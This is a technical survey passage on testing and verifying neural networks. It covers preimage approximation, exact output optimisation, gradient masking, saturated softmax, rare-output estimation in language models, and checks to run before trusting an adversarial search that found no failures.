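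PREMAP2, the successor to PREMAP, chooses more carefully which neuron to split and draws new samples when a piece contains too few. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, tested it on traffic signs partly covered by a patch of 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 pixels, which could take any colours. They aimed to cover 90% of the patches that left the answer correct, within ten minutes. On a convolutional network, PREMAP2 reached this target in 70% of cases and PREMAP in 36%. The largest patch has only 108 colour values, so the test varied far fewer inputs than the whole image contains.

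Finding whole failing regions can also help train a network before it is verified. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, trained small networks to identify states from which a controller can keep a machine safe. To find the networks' mistakes, they fitted decision trees to sampled states and collected the boxes where the trees predicted failures, much as REDS uses a random forest. They drew training examples from these boxes and kept only the real failures, so the boxes could include states that weren't failures. They then checked the final network with an exact verifier.

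Clement and colleagues compared this with training on individual failures found by projected gradient search. On a simulated robot arm, the new method proved a region safe that covered 70% of the truly safe states, compared with 49% for the gradient version, and training took 29 minutes instead of 133. On a racing task, the gradient version produced no proof within 150 minutes, while the new method took 29 minutes. On the other three tasks, the proved regions were about the same size, but the new method trained faster. On one of these, balancing a pole on a cart, they note that the failing region has curved edges, which boxes fit badly.

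### Finding the most extreme output exactly

A verifier normally returns yes or no, but a tester may want to know the worst output that any input in a box can produce. *Global optimization of objective functions represented by ReLU networks*, by Strong, Wu and colleagues (2021), shows how to turn verifiers into optimisers that find it exactly. The simplest method is bisection, which repeatedly checks whether the output can exceed some value and halves the range where the maximum could lie.

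It is better to keep track of the best output found so far while the verifier splits on neurons. In one example, the upper bound on the output is 20 before any split. The first split fixes a neuron as on in one branch and off in the other, which lowers the bound to 17 in one branch and rules out the other. Splitting on a second neuron gives two branches with bounds of 9 and 7. An actual input reaches 9, so the branch with a bound of 7 can't do better and the search ends.

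To check a robust region, the tester would minimise the margin of the correct category. If the minimum is positive, the network classifies every input in the box correctly. If it is negative, the optimiser returns the input with the worst margin, which shows where the box may need cutting.

Strong and colleagues tried this on 785 problems with a limit of two hours each, and at least one of their three exact tools solved 522. They also ran three gradient-based methods on the problems that asked for the most extreme output in a box. These methods typically finished within a second, and the best one usually came close to the exact maximum, but for some problems the gap was large. A gradient search is therefore a good way to look for exceptions before attempting a proof, but finding none does not prove that the whole region is extreme.

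### Which networks these methods can handle

The size of network a method can handle depends on what the tester wants to prove. The table lists the largest network in each set of tests, measured by number of neurons.

| Source | What the method finds or proves | Largest network | Inputs varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clement and colleagues | An exact proof over all states of a machine | 128 | 2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Most of a preimage | About 600 | Up to 784 |
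| Strong and colleagues | The exact optimum | 800 | 784 |
| Björklund and colleagues | Most of a preimage | Over 28,800 | Up to 108 |
| Dimitrov and colleagues | One adversarial box | 62,464 | 3,072 |

Even on two of the MNIST networks that were smaller than ConvBig, the first bounds were so loose that PARADE could not converge until Dimitrov and colleagues had shrunk the boxes uniformly. They attribute the loose bounds to the networks' depth and width. They also say that existing verifiers do not scale to realistic networks for ImageNet. Strong and colleagues mention approximate verifiers that can check a given box on some networks with hundreds of thousands of neurons, but the first layer of ResNet50 alone computes about 800,000 values.

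A proof about a range of camera angles would also need bounds on the images the renderer can produce from those angles. DeepG provides such bounds for rotating, scaling and shifting a flat image, but not for moving a camera around a three-dimensional object.

For a box with only two camera angles, a fine grid is a practical substitute for a proof. On a 30-by-30-degree box, a grid with quarter-degree spacing takes 14,641 evaluations. At least one grid point will fall inside any circular trap more than 0.36 degrees across.

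## When gradients mislead the search

A gradient search that finds no failures doesn't show that there are none, because the gradients may have pointed in the wrong direction or provided no useful direction. This can happen for several reasons, most of which leave signs a tester can look for.

### Saturated scores

A classifier's score flattens out as it approaches 1. The softmax computes the score from the network's raw outputs, called logits. Let m be the margin of the correct category, which is its own logit minus the logarithm of the sum of e^z over all other logits z. The score is then

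p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)),

and its slope with respect to m is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.001 at p = 0.999, so the same change in the margin moves the score 250 times less. A plateau in the score, like the one in the test profile, may therefore hide a clear slope in the margin.

Signed steps ignore the size of the slope, so small slopes do no harm unless the computer rounds them to zero. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) shows that standard software rounds the slope for the top category's logit to zero once the margin m exceeds about 16.6 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. In bf16, a 16-bit format, the limit is 5.5, which corresponds to a score of only 99.6%. The software computes the slope of the usual loss as 1/(1 + e^(−m)) − 1, and when e^(−m) is tiny, it is lost to rounding when added to 1. The equivalent formula −e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m))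 stays accurate up to a margin of about 88.

The clearest sign that gradients are misleading the search is a gradient of exactly zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in classifiers that detect whether a voter has filled in a bubble. On two neural networks, all 500 filled-in bubbles gave a zero gradient at the first step, and the average score was 1.0 to four decimal places. A linear model gave no zero gradients on bubbles.

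The remedy is to search on the logits instead of the score. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe a network for which almost every entry of the gradient was zero and gradient search was useless. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which never changes the network's answer, made the search much more effective. They also propose an objective that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. For a correctly classified image, with the logits sorted from highest to lowest, the search minimises

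(z₁ − z₂)/(z₁ − z₃).

Across 43 networks designed to resist small changes to images, average accuracy under the gradient search was 54.0% with the usual loss and 48.5% with this ratio. Using the difference z₁ − z₂ gave 49.5%, so most of the improvement came from avoiding the softmax.

Logits can also separate starting points whose scores look equally extreme. In searches that *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) describes, the score reached 100% after a couple of steps while the logits kept rising. But the score is usually the better choice for growing the box. A score of 0.9 corresponds to a margin of 2.2, and if the objective subtracted 2.2 from each margin and added up the results, one degree with a margin of 30 would outweigh two degrees of failure with a margin of −10.

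### Gradients that hold only within one linear piece

A ReLU network is exactly linear as long as the same neurons stay on, so its gradient describes only the current piece. A neuron that is off contributes nothing to the gradient, even if a small move would switch it on. Take a network with one neuron and one input between 0 and 5:

f(u) = −0.1u + max(0, u − 1).

At u = 0.5 the neuron is off and the slope is −0.1, so gradient ascent in small steps moves left and stops at u = 0, where f is 0. The maximum is 3.5, at the other end of the range.

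Yu and Gao (2024), in *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks*, give each neuron an extra variable for whether it is on or off. The search adjusts these variables along with the input, and a penalty pulls the input towards a region where the neurons are actually in those states. On a handwritten-digit network trained on attacked images, ordinary projected gradient ascent caused errors on 4.92% of images and the new method on 27.93%. On a network with standard training, the two did about equally well. Each step of the new method took about 17 times as long on the digit networks, so it makes sense to try spending that time on restarts of ordinary ascent first.

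In an earlier paper, *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, Croce and Hein (2018) picked linear pieces of the network at random and solved for the smallest change within each piece that altered the network's answer. This method needs the network's weights but doesn't follow a gradient. On two small networks and 50 images, it always found the smallest possible change, which they confirmed with an exact solver. A leading gradient attack usually came close, finding changes that averaged 3% and 7% larger than necessary on the two networks, but it had a few bad misses, the worst of which was 45% larger than necessary.

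A tester can spot this problem by comparing each step's predicted gain with its actual gain. If the gradient predicts a rise of 0.05 and the score falls, the step has probably crossed into another piece. The 2020 method by Croce and Hein halves the step size when fewer than three-quarters of recent steps have raised the objective, and continues from the best input so far. With the usual loss, it beat the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 of the 43 networks.

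### Masked gradients

Some models fail on inputs near the search's starting point, but their gradients don't lead the search there. Researchers call this gradient masking. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists three causes: operations or rounding errors that make the gradient wrong or undefined, randomness when the model runs, and gradients that are too small or too large to use. Masking often makes a defence look better than it is. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-examines a defence whose developers had reported 72% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. A search that dealt with the masking reduced this to 11%.

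Gradient masking can occur even when every part of the model is differentiable. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, put a small image-cleaning network in front of an ordinary classifier and trained it briefly at a very low learning rate. Gradient search with 50 steps and five restarts then reduced accuracy by only a few percentage points, but a search adapted to the model succeeded almost every time.

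A search with gradients should normally find more failures than one without, so the opposite result is a warning sign. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a defence based on image compression that withstands gradient attacks but collapses under black-box ones. Randomness can hide failures from both kinds of attack. When Boytsov and colleagues chose one of three masked networks at random for each query, black-box attacks became weak too. One such ensemble, built on classifiers trained to resist attacks, scored 90.8% under a standard set of attacks but 18.2% under an adapted one.

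*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) therefore recommends removing the randomness, for example by fixing the random seed, and then checking the gradients against a grid.

1. Pick a test image and between one and six directions in which to change it.
2. Evaluate the model on a grid of combinations of these changes, up to a set total size.
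3. Evaluate the same number of random combinations.
4. Run a gradient search that can move only in the same directions.

If the grid finds failing regions that the gradient search misses, the tester should distrust the gradients. Lucas and colleagues made this comparison on an ordinary network and on one with k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer and was already known to mask gradients. The table gives the share of vulnerable images that each search found, where an image counts as vulnerable if any search found a failure.

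| Network | Directions | Grid | Random points | Gradient, 1 run | Gradient, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 to 6 | 98% | 99% | 92% | 100% |
| Ordinary | 6 | 97% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 1 to 6 | 95% | 88% | 63% | 91% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 6 | 100% | 81% | 64% | 83% |

With six directions the grid has up to 531,441 points, so it could do better than gradient search just by trying more inputs. The ordinary network is a control for this. On that network, 20 gradient runs found every vulnerable image, which suggests that the misses on the other network come from its gradients. The overall gap between 95% and 91% is small, though. With one direction, the grid was one percentage point ahead of 20 gradient runs, and with two directions it was five points behind.

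A grid covers the whole input space when the search is over two camera angles. An image has thousands of pixel values, so six directions are a tiny sample of its input space, and agreement along them is weak evidence of agreement along others.

### Simulators that give no gradients

Many realistic simulators can't supply gradients. CARLA and AirSim, which researchers use to test self-driving cars and drones, run on Unreal Engine, a video-game engine that isn't differentiable. Differentiable renderers such as Mitsuba lack the moving objects and complex weather that these tests need.

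Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation*, connect Unreal Engine and Mitsuba in a program called UNDREAM. Unreal Engine renders the scene, the model under test processes the image, and backpropagation gives the gradient with respect to the pixels. UNDREAM passes this gradient through a copy of the scene in Mitsuba to work out how to change an object's surface pattern, then puts the new pattern back into Unreal Engine. In a demonstration with no limit on the pattern, a vision model's classification accuracy fell from 100% to 9.5%.

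The gradient comes from the copy, so it may be wrong where the copy renders differently from Unreal. The next Unreal image shows whether the step worked. UNDREAM also provides gradients only for surface patterns. A user can set the camera angle, weather and lighting, but the search has no gradient to follow for these settings, so UNDREAM wouldn't directly help to grow a region of camera angles.

When there are only a few such inputs, finite differences are more practical. Six viewpoint parameters take 12 simulator runs per gradient, two for each parameter. The nudge has to be large enough to change more than a few pixels, and both runs need the same random seed, or random traffic could hide the nudge's effect. If halving the nudge changes the estimated slope a lot, the estimate is unreliable.

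### Text and other discrete inputs

In text, a gradient can only suggest substitutions. A language model represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a list of numbers, so its output has a gradient with respect to those numbers. The gradient gives a value for each possible token at each position, and the difference between two values estimates how much the output would rise if one token replaced the other. If the value is 0.3 for the current token and 1.1 for another, the estimated rise is 0.8. But the estimate is reliable only for small changes, and substituting a token can be a large one, so the real change may be smaller or even negative.

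In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used such estimates to work out how often small language models rank a given token first on random text, such as strings of Python tokens. They chose tokens that rank first between once in 100,000 texts and once in a billion. Each method was limited to 65,536 model runs, so random sampling would usually produce no examples.

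Wu and Hilton's first gradient method averages the gradient's estimates of each token's effect over many texts, then draws the promising tokens more often. It corrects for this by counting a text drawn 1,000 times as often as normal only a thousandth as much. The second method changes one token at a time, using the gradient to propose a substitution and the model's actual output to decide whether to accept it. The first method worked better on smaller models and the second on larger ones. Wu and Hilton attribute this difference to interactions between tokens. For example, if the output is high only when the last two tokens match, every token has the same average effect over random texts, so the first method does not draw any of them more often.

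No practical search can find some rare outputs. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

Wu and Hilton found that the two gradient methods beat methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations. Parulekar and Liu (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, using the same models and kinds of text. For the rarest outputs, the gradient methods often found no example and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted all estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which removed the zeros, but a tester wouldn't normally know those probabilities.

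Parulekar and Liu search the space of activations, which vary continuously. They move a population of activations towards the rare output in stages, so that a probability of one in 100 million becomes, for example, eight stages of one in ten. To help keep the population realistic, they use the gradient of a formula that describes which activations are typical, not the gradient of the model's output. Without this gradient, the best settings had about twice the error, even with twice as many steps. The method estimates a probability but doesn't return a text, and the activations it reaches may not correspond to any text.

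Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, use neither sampling nor search. They calculate how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer, and their method's advantage over random sampling grows as the event gets rarer. So far they have shown this only for networks with random weights, not trained ones. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) uses sampling and measures progress toward the rare event with the model's internal representations. For one story prompt, its estimates of the same probability ranged from 5 to 13 in 100,000 across a dozen settings. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as in its infancy.

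### Extremes far from the training data

Even an accurate gradient can lead to an extreme that exists only in the model. This matters most when the model predicts a real property, such as the strength of a material, and the goal is to find the best design.

Suppose the true strength at setting u is 12u − u², which peaks at 36 when u = 6. A designer measures it at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and fits a straight line, 2 + 8u. Between 0 and 4, the line never differs from the true strength by more than 2. But its slope is 8 everywhere, so gradient ascent over the range from 0 to 12 ends at 12, where the line predicts 98 and the true strength is 0. Searching for a region instead of a point doesn't help. The line predicts at least 50 from 6 to 12, which looks like a large and pure region, although the true strength never exceeds 36.

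Neural networks can behave in the same way. A ReLU network has a finite number of linear pieces, so any straight line away from the data eventually enters a final piece, where every logit changes at a constant rate. If one logit rises faster than the others, its score approaches 1 and stays close to it, and a box could grow forever if the inputs had no limits.

Whether such a region counts as a false result depends on what the search is meant to find out. A classifier's 100% confidence about meaningless images is a real property of the classifier, though perhaps an unimportant one, whereas a predicted strength of 98 is wrong.

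The usual sign that gradients have misled a search is that it ends at the edge of the allowed range, far from any data. A second model fitted to the same data can also reveal the problem. In the example, a quadratic fit differs from the line by at most 2 between 0 and 4, but by 98 at 12. The designer can limit the search to inputs near the data, measure the best one, refit the model and repeat. If the range is limited to 0 to 4, the search ends at 4, where the prediction is 34 and the true strength is 32. The designer can also weight inputs by how likely they are, as Dawson and colleagues do with scenarios.

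A formula for what is likely can be wrong far from the data. Parulekar and Liu traced some of their worst underestimates to rare activations that their formula described badly. Gradients may also get worse there. With large changes to images, *Keep It Real* found that gradients from a substitute model sometimes worked better than the true ones, possibly because the images no longer resembled the training data.

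### Checks before trusting a search that found nothing

These checks can show that the search would have missed failures that exist, but proving that there are no failures requires a verifier.

1. Start the search near a known failure, or plant one in a copy of the model, and see whether the search finds it.
2. Count the exact zeros in the gradient. If there are many, switch to logits or higher-precision arithmetic.
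3. Compare the gradient with finite differences. *DRIFT* (2025) does this along ten random directions per image, with three step sizes. A match shows that the gradient is correct nearby, but not that it leads to failures.
4. Use more steps and more restarts, and allow larger changes. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) varies the number of steps from 1 to 200 and the allowed change per pixel from 2/255 to 64/255. If the search fails even with very large changes, it is probably broken. Success with large changes is weaker evidence, because the defence with the reported 72% accuracy had passed that test.
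5. Run a gradient-free search with the same computing budget. It shouldn't find failures that the gradient search misses.
6. Fix any random seeds and sweep a grid over a few directions, both on this model and on an ordinary one.
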